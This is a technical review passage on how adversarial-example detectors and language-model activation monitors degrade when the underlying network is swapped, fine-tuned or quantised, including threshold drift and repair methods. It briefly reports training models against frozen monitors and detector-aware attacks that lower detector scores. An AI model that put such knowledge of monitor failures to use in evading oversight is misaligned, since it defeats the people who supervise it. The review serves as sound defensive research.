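The advantage depends on how much data the developer has for the new backbone. Averaged over the three datasets, the AUCs were:

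| Share of the data used | Trained afresh | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.789 | 0.764 |
| 5% | 0.850 | 0.878 |
| 10% | 0.856 | 0.903 |
| 25% | 0.854 | 0.918 |
| 100% | 0.850 | 0.918 |

With 1% of the data, fresh training does better overall, but results vary widely by dataset. On SVHN, the adapted detector was well ahead at 1%, with an AUC of 0.903 against 0.771 for fresh training. On STL-10, where 1% is about 90 images, the adapted detector reached only 0.564 against 0.727, and it did not take a clear lead until it had 25% of the data.

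The fresh detector hardly improves with more than 5% of the data, possibly because the researchers trained it so briefly. They limited each pass to 20 batches of 128 images and made only five passes on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The fresh detector therefore got 100 updates from scratch, while the adapted detector started with a part that had already been trained for longer. With more training, the fresh detector might catch up on these two datasets. But short training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because on SVHN both detectors got 30 passes and the gap was larger, at 0.938 against 0.819.

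It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from reusing the old detector. The AUC fell to 0.819 when the researchers removed the correction and kept only the new projections and the frozen graph, and also when they kept the correction but replaced the old backbone's nodes with zeros. Training from scratch gave 0.840, so the old graph did not help unless the detector could also use the old backbone on each image.

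Another possible explanation is that an image altered to fool the new backbone affects the old one differently, and the disagreement between the two could be a sign of an attack. Telling the explanations apart would require training a fresh detector with access to both backbones, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not do. Their description also does not make clear whether the attacks accounted for the old backbone when trying to lower the detector's score. If the attacks ignored it, the adapted detector faced a weaker attack than the fresh one.

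### What the figure for direct reuse shows

The AUC of 0.299 is worse than guessing, but it came from a severe test quite unlike ordinary transfer learning. It is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that detection "loses its ability" when the network changes.

None of the new backbones was a student of the old one. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained all the classifiers independently, so there was no reason for the channels of two networks to be in the same order. The two-unit example suggests that a detector would fail under these conditions even if both networks had the same architecture. They did not test that case, for instance by moving a detector between two ResNet18 networks trained from different random starts, which would have shown how much of the failure comes from the new architecture and how much from separate training. The old and new classifiers also had the same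 classes and the same kind of images, whereas a typical student has new classes, new images and much the same backbone.

The lowest figure, 0.141 for MobileNetV2, has an additional cause. The researchers copied the old projections to the new backbone only where the widths matched, and left the new projections at random values elsewhere. For MobileNetV2, the frozen part of the detector therefore received random mixtures of activations, which made the result little like the old detector and something nobody would use in practice.

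Neither of these points explains why the AUC was so far below 0.5, since a detector that has lost all useful information should score about 0.5. The likely reason is that the attacks were optimised against the detector. Each attack searched for a change ξ to the image that maximised

(classification loss at x + ξ) − (detector's loss at x + ξ if the correct answer were "clean")

The second term rewards the attacker for lowering the detector's score. For example, a detector that cannot recognise attacks might give four clean images scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If an attack ignored the detector, the adversarial versions would get similar scores, and the AUC would be about 0.5. If a detector-aware attack instead lowered each score by 1.5, the adversarial images would score −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. There are 16 ways to pair an adversarial image with a clean one, and the adversarial image would have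 the higher score in only three of them. The AUC would fall to 0.19, although the detector's ability to recognise attacks had not changed.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far take an AUC below 0.5 as a sign that the new backbone does not preserve the order of the scores. That is probably true, but the AUC alone is not enough to tell whether the old detector ranks images backwards or has no useful information and is easy to manipulate. Bakker and Louizos found that transplanted monitors scored close to 0.5 with no attacker involved, which suggests the second explanation, at least for language-model monitors. An operator cannot fix the detector by reversing its scores to turn 0.299 into 0.701, because a detector-aware attacker would then push the reversed score down.

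The adapted detector faced the same kinds of attack and still reached an AUC of 0.877, so the attacks alone do not explain the result. A detector with good information about the new backbone can largely withstand them, and the old detector evidently lacked that information. The paper gives no AUC for the old detector on its original backbone under the same attacks, so it is hard to tell how far its performance fell.

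The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a detector fails when its backbone is replaced by an independently trained one, but weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers note that direct reuse is especially sensitive to mismatched activations, and they base their main claims on the comparison with fresh training.

### What adaptation costs

Adapting the detector requires labelled images, because the attack that produces the training examples uses each image's correct class. The developer also has to run that attack on the new backbone. Training a new detector from scratch has the same requirements, so adaptation reduces this work only if it needs fewer images. It needed fewer on SVHN, but on STL-10 it was not clearly better than fresh training until it had somewhere between about 900 and 2,300 images.

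The larger drawback comes after training, when the correction needs the old backbone's activations for every image. The operator therefore has to keep the old network and run it alongside the new one for as long as the detector is in use. This defeats the purpose of changing networks if the aim was to save computing time. ResNet34 takes about twice as much computation as ResNet18, so an operator who switches from ResNet34 to ResNet18 and keeps the adapted detector has to run both, which takes about three times as much computation as ResNet18 alone. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call this the main practical trade-off and suggest training a smaller network to imitate the old backbone's nodes.

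Language-model monitors can be moved to a new model without retraining. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) ran 600 unlabelled sentences through an old and a new model and calculated the rotation that best lined up the two sets of activations. They then applied the rotation to the monitor's weights, after which the old model was no longer needed. The method also allows reflections, so it can undo a swap of two units. Across 30 ordered pairs of models, the monitors kept between 94% and 99.5% of their advantage over guessing on three tasks that depended only on the prompt. More flexible maps matched the sentences' activations more closely but produced worse monitors.

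When an attacker had 20 attempts to evade the transferred monitors by adding text to a prompt, the monitors caught 50% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Monitors trained on the new model caught 83%. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts are available.

The same shortcut may work less well for adversarial images, because images that fool the old backbone may not fool the new one. A map fitted only on ordinary images contains no information about where attacks on the new backbone lie.

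## When only the weights change

Fine-tuning keeps the teacher's layers and their widths, and the student's units start in the teacher's order, so a frozen detector runs on the student without raising an error. But the activations for the same input change, which is known as drift. How much drift harms a detector depends on the direction of the drift and on what the detector computes.

Most of the measurements come from activation monitors in language models and not from adversarial-example detectors. The basic geometry is the same for both.

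### Drift and linear detectors

Consider a detector that reads one fixed direction w, of length 1, and gives the activations u a score of

s(u) = w·u + b

Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector d to the activations of every input. The new score is

w·(u + d) + b = s(u) + w·d

If transfer learning shifts every activation by the same vector d, every score from a linear detector with weights w changes by w·d, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same however large d is. If d is perpendicular to w, the scores don't change at all. In a layer with thousands of units, a shift in a random direction is almost perpendicular to w, so a linear detector can tolerate a lot of drift.

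The AUC can change if clean and adversarial inputs move differently. If clean inputs move by d₀ and adversarial ones by d₁, the gap between their average scores changes by w·(d₁ − d₀).

Fine-tuning can also rotate the activations. Suppose the clean and adversarial activations form two round clouds with the same spread, and w points from one centre to the other. The class separation D is the distance between the centres, measured in standard deviations. If the line between the centres turns by an angle θ and the detector still uses w, the separation in its scores becomes D cos θ. The spread of the scores stays the same because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction.

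To get the AUC, pick one adversarial and one clean input at random. The difference between their scores is normally distributed with mean D and standard deviation √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a detector that starts with a separation of 3, this gives:

| Rotation | Separation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
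| 0° | 3.0 | 0.983 |
| 30° | 2.6 | 0.967 |
| 60° | 1.5 | 0.856 |
| 80° | 0.5 | 0.644 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 |

A rotation of 30° lowers this detector's AUC by only 0.016. The drop is larger for a weaker detector. With an initial separation of 1.5, the same rotation lowers the AUC from 0.856 to 0.821.

A rotation may also leave the detector's AUC unchanged. Suppose the centres are 3 apart along w, and fine-tuning adds a gap of 1.73 in a perpendicular direction. The line between the centres turns by 30°, but their separation along w is still 3, so the frozen detector's AUC is still 0.983. A detector refitted to the new direction would have a separation of 3.46 and an AUC of 0.993.

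### Drift and distance-based detectors

Detectors that measure distances are more sensitive to drift. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the Mahalanobis detector stored a class mean of (2, 0), a variance of 0.25 in each coordinate and a threshold of 9.21. A clean image at (2.3, 0.4) scored 1.0. Suppose fine-tuning shifts every point by (0, 1.5). The clean image moves to (2.3, 1.9) and scores (0.3² + 1.9²) / 0.25 = 14.8, so the detector flags it. A linear detector that uses only the first coordinate still computes 2.3 for this image and 0.2 for the adversarial one.

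The reason is visible in the formula. If every activation shifts by d, the Mahalanobis score becomes

M(u + d) = M(u) + 2dᵀS⁻¹(u − μ) + dᵀS⁻¹d

The last term is never negative and is the same for every image of the class. In the example it is 1.5² / 0.25 = 9. The middle term depends on the image (it is 4.8 for this one), so it can change the ranking. This is how the earlier shift of (1.5, −1) made the adversarial image score lower than the clean one. A common shift cannot change the ranking under a linear detector.

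The last term also adds up over all the units in a layer. If each of 512 uncorrelated units shifts by half of its standard deviation, the average score of clean images rises from 512 to 640. The scores had a standard deviation of 32 before the shift, so the average rises by four standard deviations. The score of a linear detector that projects onto a random direction in the same layer typically changes by only half a standard deviation.

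Shifts in units that normally vary little distort the score most, because S⁻¹ magnifies them. If the second coordinate in the example had a variance of 0.01, a shift of 0.3 would add 9 to the score.

Image classifiers trained on one group of classes after another have the same problem, which *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) calls prototype drift. The stored class means become outdated when training updates the network, and a classifier that picks the nearest mean becomes biased towards recently trained classes. The detector of Lee and colleagues stores the same kind of class means. Kernel density has a similar weakness, because when activations shift away from the stored ones, the density falls for both clean and adversarial images.

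### Twelve updates to two language models

The most extensive test of frozen monitors comes from Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, who fitted linear monitors to Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two language models with open weights. There were four monitoring tasks:

- **Harmfulness:** recognising harmful requests.
- **Privacy:** recognising text that contains personal data.
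- **Refusal:** separating unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming, using a set of prompts called XSTest.
- **High stakes:** recognising high-stakes situations in synthetic text.

For each task, Duan fitted monitors at six layers and repeated the fitting five times on different subsets of the training examples. He then updated the models in twelve ways and ran the unchanged monitors on the updated versions.

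Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores numbers at lower precision so that a model needs fewer resources to run. The other seven used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that also needs fewer resources. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. Duan trained LoRA versions for general instructions, for refusing unsafe requests and for removing personal data, and tested each with BA kept separate and with BA merged into W. The seventh was QLoRA, which trains the thin matrices on top of a quantised model.

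Some quantised versions of Gemma were not available, which left 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training subset. Duan calls each combination a cell.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other weight-only quantisation | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
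| Quantised weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation barely affected the monitors, but fine-tuning often damaged them. Duan attributes this to quantisation being designed to preserve what the model computes, which fine-tuning is not. Merging made almost no difference, and the same cells failed with or without it, so the damage came from the changed weights rather than the software that applied them. The median changes for three separately trained refusal versions were within 0.024 of each other.

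The frequency of large drops (0.05 or more) depended heavily on the monitoring task. They occurred in 57% of privacy cells, 36% of harmfulness cells, 21% of high-stakes cells and 8% of refusal cells. A third of the cells for each task are quantised models, which had only 16 large drops in total, so the share among fine-tuned models alone must have been at least 82% for privacy and at most 12% for refusal.

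Some of this contrast comes from the AUC scale. The median AUC before any update was 0.848 for privacy and 0.993 for refusal. If the classes were round clouds of points, a rotation of about 36° would lower the privacy monitor's AUC by 0.05, while the same drop for the refusal monitor would take about 50°. But the median losses were 0.089 for privacy and 0.005 for refusal, which correspond to rotations of roughly 47° and 24°, so the privacy signal does seem to have moved further.

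Duan suggests that personal data is a fine detail of the text, which the model may represent in low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Some of the fine-tuning also retrained the models on this kind of text, which could also explain the result. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tests neither.

Duan also tried to predict the losses from information available before an update, such as its type, the monitor's original AUC and the geometry of the old activations. For a family of updates left out of the predictor's training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a simple table of averages. The predictor had a smaller advantage for a model left out of training, where the correlation was 0.67 against 0.64 for the table. A developer could use such predictions to decide which monitors to check first.

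### Has the signal moved or disappeared?

A frozen monitor can fail because that layer of the updated model no longer separates the two classes, or because it still separates them but along a different direction. Fitting a new monitor on the updated model helps distinguish these causes. If the new monitor works, the layer still separates the classes.

Duan refitted the monitors in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC, so the signal in these cells had almost always moved rather than disappeared.

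Dingeto (2026) shows in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that changing a model's weights can either remove the signal a monitor reads or move it. In one experiment, he trained a language model to bring its activations closer to reconstructions of themselves. The model predicted text as well as before, but the signal was lost, and even newly fitted monitors could no longer read the facts that the activations used to contain. In another experiment, he continued a model's training. Monitors fitted earlier fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, but the signal had only moved, and a linear map plus a constant shift, fitted without labels, restored the monitors in all nine cases.

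A monitor can also fail because the model is trained against it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports an experiment in which training against a frozen monitor moved harmful activations across the monitor's decision boundary, although the classes remained separable.

If the signal has moved, a developer may be able to repair the monitor without labelled examples. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models, fitted an alignment map A from the new activations u′ to the old ones, and then applied the frozen monitor h to Au′.

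Duan tested the repair on a separate grid of 216 cells. The monitors in 105 of them had not lost enough to need it, and the map repaired all of the other 111. The criterion was lenient, counting a repair if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, but the repaired monitors performed about as well as the originals. Privacy monitors reached AUCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model, and harmfulness monitors reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. When Duan deliberately mismatched the prompts before fitting the map, the monitors got worse, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the two models.

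For a linear monitor, the developer can build the map A into the monitor's weights w by replacing them with Aᵀw, because w·(Au′) = (Aᵀw)·u′. Alpman and Altun did this with their rotation.

A similar repair exists for class means and covariances. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) fits a matrix W for each class that carries activations from the old image network to the updated one. It then replaces the stored statistics with

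μ_new = μ_old + Δ and S_new = W S_old Wᵀ

where Δ is the average change in the activations of the images used for fitting. The updated statistics go into a Mahalanobis distance, which the method uses to classify images. An adversarial-example detector based on the same distance would need the same statistics, but it would also need a new threshold and, if it combines several layers, new layer weights.

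### Large rotations with little loss

The XSTest results in Tsatsos's *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* look very different from Duan's headline figures. Tsatsos fitted linear monitors to four base models, which are language models before any chat training, and applied each base model's monitor unchanged to two models derived from it. One was the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1.

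XSTest suits this experiment because its safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. Tsatsos always tested a monitor on types of prompt missing from its training data. He measured rotation as the angle between the old and new directions from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUC on base model | AUC on successor, frozen | AUC on successor, refitted |
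|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
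| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The rotations ranged from 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The estimates are rough, and the confidence interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes losses of up to 0.045. The changes were similar on a second set of 1,974 prompts, which Tsatsos never used for training, ranging from −0.015 to +0.053.

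The last column shows that a refitted monitor beat the frozen one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. This loss is hard to see in the comparison with the base model because the successors separate safe and unsafe prompts a little better than the base models do, which roughly offset it.

Rotation alone would have left the frozen monitors with 82% to 86% of the class separation available in the distilled models, but the monitors kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation may have been perpendicular to the monitors' weights, where it has no effect on their scores. This explanation is tentative because the instruction-tuned models show no such consistent advantage.

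Tsatsos also checked whether distillation had rotated the safety direction more than other directions. He built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". These rotated about as much as the safety direction, so its rotation mostly reflects a general change in the model.

### What might explain the difference

The two studies disagree much less when they use the same prompts. Duan's refusal monitor also used XSTest, and its median loss was only 0.005. His largest losses were for privacy, which Tsatsos did not test.

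The task cannot explain the whole gap, though, because Bakker and Louizos found larger losses than Duan on XSTest as well. They followed Duan's setup with the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, fine-tuning them on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Frozen linear monitors lost between 0.048 and 0.098 AUC, averaged over six layers. Averages may look worse than Duan's medians if a few monitors fail badly, and his median for refusal includes the quantised models, but it is unclear whether these differences account for all of it.

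The studies also chose layers differently. Tsatsos used the layer that worked best on the training prompts, while Duan and Bakker and Louizos included six fixed layers, some of them early in the network. But Tsatsos also ran a simpler monitor at every layer, and its largest loss at any layer was 0.030, so avoiding bad layers is unlikely to be the main reason for his good results.

The monitors also read different tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of the plain prompt. Duan used only the final token of a prompt in chat format, just before the model starts to answer. Averaging may cancel out some of the drift in individual tokens, and training on refusals may have its strongest effect right before an answer. Duan found that, in 12 cells, monitors that read the model's response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030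 for those that read the prompt.

The amount of fine-tuning does not seem to explain the difference, since distillation on 800,000 examples is far more training than a small LoRA update. The breadth of the training might explain it, because training on one narrow task could disturb the directions that a monitor for that task uses, while broad training may change most directions about equally. Duan's privacy results fit this idea, but his refusal results do not, because training on refusals left the refusal monitor fairly stable. The starting models also differed, since of Duan's and Tsatsos's models, only Duan's had already had instruction training.

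Some updates change a model's activations too little to test a monitor much. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested the monitors on models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. The models' activations were almost identical to those of the originals, and no monitor's AUC changed by more than 0.002.

Neither Duan nor Tsatsos varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each one matters. For now, developers can't reliably predict how a frozen monitor will perform after the next update from a good result with distillation or a bad one with LoRA, so they should test it on each updated model.

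### Does good alignment predict a good monitor?

Measuring how closely the old and new activations agree may not be a reliable substitute for that test. Tsatsos found no clear relation between the angle of rotation and the change in AUC. Alpman and Altun found something similar when they moved monitors between different language models, which is a bigger change than fine-tuning but raises the same question.

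Their clearest example uses MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The direction carried over from the old model and the one fitted on the new model had a cosine of only about 0.13, or an angle of about 83°. A rotation that large would destroy nearly all of the separation in the round-cloud example, yet the transferred monitor kept about 95% of its advantage over guessing. With thousands of activations, several nearly perpendicular directions can carry much the same signal, so monitors that use different directions can work almost equally well.

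A close fit between the activations does not guarantee that a monitor will transfer well either. Alpman and Altun compared a plain rotation with more flexible maps. Fitted to 600 sentences, the rotation matched activations from other sentences with an average cosine of 0.60, and the transferred monitors had a median AUC of 0.88 over four tasks. The flexible maps reached higher cosines, 0.66 to 0.71, but lower AUCs, 0.81 to 0.85. Using 20,000 sentences did not change the order.

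This is because a map fitted to reproduce activations mainly fits the directions in which they vary most. In the larger set of sentences, a quarter of the directions accounted for 97.3% of the variance, but about 40% of the signal that the mathematics monitor used lay outside that quarter. Ridge regression is a standard way to fit a linear map. Unlike a rotation, it shrinks directions, and here it shrank those with the least variance about seven times as much as those with the most. This hardly affected the map's overall fit but made the monitor work less well.

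However, a rotation recovered only about half of the drift in Dingeto's experiment with continued training. The best kind of map therefore depends on how the model changed, and a developer who repairs a monitor this way still needs some labelled examples to check that it works. This check matters even more for a Mahalanobis detector, which gives extra weight to the low-variance directions that flexible maps tend to shrink.

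### From language-model monitors to image detectors

Shifts and rotations have these effects on any linear detector, whether its input is text or images. Quantisation probably harms image detectors less than fine-tuning does, because it is meant to preserve what a network computes. The test for whether a signal has moved or disappeared can also be used with image detectors, but it takes more care.

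Unlike a harmful request, an adversarial image may stop being adversarial when the model changes. If the image no longer fools the model, a detector that doesn't flag it is correct. To distinguish drift from attacks that no longer work, researchers have to create new adversarial images against the student and fit the new detector on them.

The sizes of the losses probably do not carry over to adversarial-example detectors. Many of these detectors measure distances or combine several layers, while Duan and Tsatsos tested linear monitors on one layer at a time. Their models also kept the same task, whereas an image student often has new classes and new images as well as new weights. Someone may also be trying to evade the student's detector, and neither study involved such an attacker. It is also uncertain whether Duan's repair would work for images, because harmful and harmless requests are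 both ordinary text, while adversarial images are unusual by design.

Many image detectors have several stored parts, and a developer might update only some of them, such as the reference activations in an LID detector. Bakker and Louizos tested a similar update on their monitors based on distances to reference texts. When these monitors calculated distances over six layers together and kept the old reference activations, they lost at most 0.042 after fine-tuning, less than ordinary linear monitors. Recalculating the reference activations on the updated model did not reliably help, and in one case it increased the loss from 0.033 to 0.058.

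An image detector can fail completely when only part of it is updated, even if the network's weights stay the same. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) built an adversarial-image detector that used a regression to combine Mahalanobis distances from five layers of an image network. It separated the classes perfectly in a pilot with 100 images of each. They then recalculated the means and covariances on a much larger collection, which made the average distance 6.75 times as large. The old regression, trained on the smaller distances, caught none of their 1,002 adversarial images.

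### How much of an image classifier to retrain

Kim and colleagues also compared adversarial detection on three image classifiers that decide whether a picture of a face is real or a deepfake. The attacker alters a deepfake slightly so that it passes as real. They fine-tuned all three classifiers from the same backbone, a version of the image network CLIP, with the same data and settings, but to different degrees. They trained only a new last layer in the first, used LoRA to update about 1% of the backbone's parameters in the second, and trained everything in the third.

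Their detector smooths each picture x with a small median filter T, which replaces every pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. It then measures how much the classifier's output f changes:

s(x) = |f(T(x)) − f(x)|

An adversarial change often depends on fine pixel patterns that the filter removes, so filtering should change the output more for adversarial pictures than for others. In a pilot with the classifier with only a new last layer, the average change was 31.06 for adversarial pictures and 0.85 for real ones.

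Kim and colleagues expected the signal to weaken as fine-tuning changed more of the backbone. The classifier with only a new last layer should then have come first, followed by LoRA and full fine-tuning. These are the AUCs on uncompressed pictures from four sources:

| Training | Their own generated faces | Other AI-generated pictures | Face swaps | Transferred expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
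| Last layer only | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| LoRA (about 1%) | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Everything | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The hypothesis failed. LoRA changed very little of the backbone but gave the weakest signal on all four sources. On face swaps and transferred expressions, full fine-tuning did about as well as training only the last layer, and it did better after JPEG compression at quality 80, with AUCs of 0.64 and 0.69 against 0.56 and 0.58.

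Three publicly released classifiers with the same backbone gave no more support to the idea. The best of them, EFFORT, modifies much of the backbone, yet its AUCs on uncompressed images were between 0.81 and 0.98. This comparison is less well controlled because EFFORT's developers used different training data.

The experiment shows that fine-tuning can affect how strongly a classifier responds to the filter, and that the share of weights changed predicts this effect poorly. It does not show how a frozen detector performs under drift, because the filter test stores no activations from an earlier network and calculates its score afresh on each classifier.

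Even that conclusion needs some caution, because the attacks targeted networks other than the three classifiers in the table. If a picture never fooled the LoRA classifier, there is little reason to expect that filtering it would change the output. The low AUCs for LoRA may therefore partly reflect failed attacks. EFFORT, by contrast, was one of the attack's targets for the generated faces, on which it reached 0.98.

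## When the ranking survives but the alarm rate does not

After an update, a detector can rank inputs as well as before and still flag far too many clean inputs or miss most attacks, because its old threshold no longer suits the new scores.

Suppose clean inputs have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The operator wants a false-positive rate of 1% and therefore sets the threshold at 2.33. Adversarial inputs have the same spread around a mean of 3. Fine-tuning then adds the same amount to every score:

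| Shift in every score | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

The AUC stays the same, but with 10,000 clean inputs a day, the shift of +1 raises daily false alarms from 100 to about 920, and the shift of −1 lowers them to about four.

A detector fails closed if it flags too many clean inputs, and fails open if it flags too few inputs of any kind. Users will probably complain about a detector that fails closed. Failing open is harder to notice because the operator sees only a drop in alarms, which looks like an improvement.

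If fine-tuning multiplies every score by 1.5, the ranking also stays the same, but the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 6%.

A looser threshold makes the relative increase in false positives smaller, but the shift adds more false alarms in total. With a target of 5%, the threshold is 1.64, and a shift of +1 raises the false-positive rate to 26%. This is about five times the target, compared with nine times for the 1% threshold.

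### Sixteen updates to public language models

The most detailed measurements of this problem come from activation monitors for harmful requests, not from adversarial-example detectors. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept a linear monitor and its threshold fixed while replacing the language model it monitored with an updated version. They tested 16 such pairs of public models, two of them on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 cases.

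For each pair, Shire and Kim trained the monitor on the older model's activations, chose the layer with the best AUC and set the threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the same prompts through the newer model without refitting anything. A 1% threshold set on 1,000 prompts depends on about the ten highest scores, so a different choice of prompts can move it noticeably. To average this out, they redrew 1,000 times the split between prompts used to set the threshold and prompts used to test it.

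They counted a monitor as failing closed if its false-positive rate at least doubled and as failing open if the rate fell to half or less. Ten of the 18 cases failed closed, one failed open and seven did neither. These are some of the results:

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | True-positive rate before | After | AUC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 0.396 | 0.791 | 0.917 | 0.911 |
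| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruction-tuned | 6.8 | 0.413 | 0.681 | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models | 3.2 | 0.420 | 0.570 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruction-tuned | 1.6 | 0.371 | 0.427 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.738 | 0.365 | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last step of training | 0.9 | 0.828 | 0.814 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

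In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiplier of 17.4 is an average over the redraws, so it differs from the ratio of these two rates.) The AUC fell by only 0.0058, and it changed by no more than that in the other 17 cases.

The true-positive rate rose after the update in all ten cases that failed closed, but only because the monitors flagged more of everything. The monitor for Mistral-7B-Instruct instead caught half as many harmful requests as before. Its AUC changed about as little as in the worst case of failing closed, and in the same direction, so an operator could not have used AUC to tell which failure had happened.

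False alarms also rose on safe prompts that sound dangerous. At one layer of Mistral-7B, the monitor flagged 5.3% of XSTest's safe prompts before instruction tuning and 48.0% after. Nonlinear monitors were affected too. When Shire and Kim replaced the linear monitors with a small neural network in nine of the cases, the false-positive rate at least doubled in seven, compared with eight for the linear monitors.

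Loosening the threshold from a 1% to a 5% target false-positive rate helped, though less than the counts suggest. At the 5% target, five cases failed closed and one failed open. Another five no longer counted as failures, mostly because their false-positive rates had dropped below the cut-off of twice the original. Those rates were 2.1 to 3.2 times the original at the 1% target and still 1.6 to 1.8 times at the 5% target.

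### Which updates move the threshold most

In the first phase of the study, eight of the nine cases that started from a base model failed closed. In the second phase, which consisted almost entirely of updates to models that already had instruction training, only three of nine failed in either direction. The first instruction training may do most of the harm, but the prompt format could also explain the difference, because Shire and Kim used plain prompts in the first phase and mostly chat format in the second.

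The format clearly matters in some cases. In both second-phase updates where the monitor failed closed, the text around the prompt changed along with the weights. When Shire and Kim used only the activations at the last position of the input, one of these two monitors failed open and the other failed in neither direction. They also reselected the layers for that comparison, so it does not isolate the effect of position.

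Another study supports the suspicion about base models. *The base case*, an anonymous submission made public on the reviewing site OpenReview in October 2026, tested monitors across the training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. According to Shire and Kim, it used a threshold with a 5% target and found that the rankings held up while the threshold drifted. Updates to a base model moved the threshold more than updates to a model that had already been through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. The study too concludes that operators should test a monitor at its actual threshold after every update.

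The choice of fine-tuning data also affects the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times the target for general instructions and 21 times the target for safety data. After 100 steps, these figures had fallen to 1.4 and 10.

The contrast arises partly because a large drift can ruin a threshold even when it is almost perpendicular to the monitor's direction. At the layer Shire and Kim had chosen for the monitor, both kinds of training moved the average harmless prompt almost perpendicular to that direction. After 25 steps, the cosine between the shift and the monitor's direction was −0.001 for general instructions and 0.041 for safety data. But the safety shift was 51 units long, where one unit is the usual standard deviation of an activation,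 so it moved harmless prompts by about 2.1 units along the monitor's direction. The general shift was 29 units long and moved them by only about 0.04 units the other way.

Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the harmful side, though they present this as an interpretation. It fits the idea that training a model on the subject a monitor covers disturbs that monitor in particular.

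Training a model against a frozen monitor can also move the model's activations across the monitor's threshold. In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, models trained this way still gave largely harmful answers.

### Mean and spread

A monitor's scores can change in complicated ways, but two numbers explain most of what happens to its false-positive rate. Shire and Kim take the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the harmless prompts' scores before the update, and the corresponding μ₁ and σ₁ afterwards. They then shift and stretch each old score s:

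s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁ / σ₀

The share of the s′ that reach the old threshold is the model's estimate of the new false-positive rate.

For example, suppose an update raises the mean of the detector's scores on clean inputs from 0 to 0.8 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.3. If the scores are normally distributed, the false-positive rate at a threshold of 2.33 rises from 1% to about 12%. The shift alone would raise it to about 6%, and the wider spread alone to about 4%.

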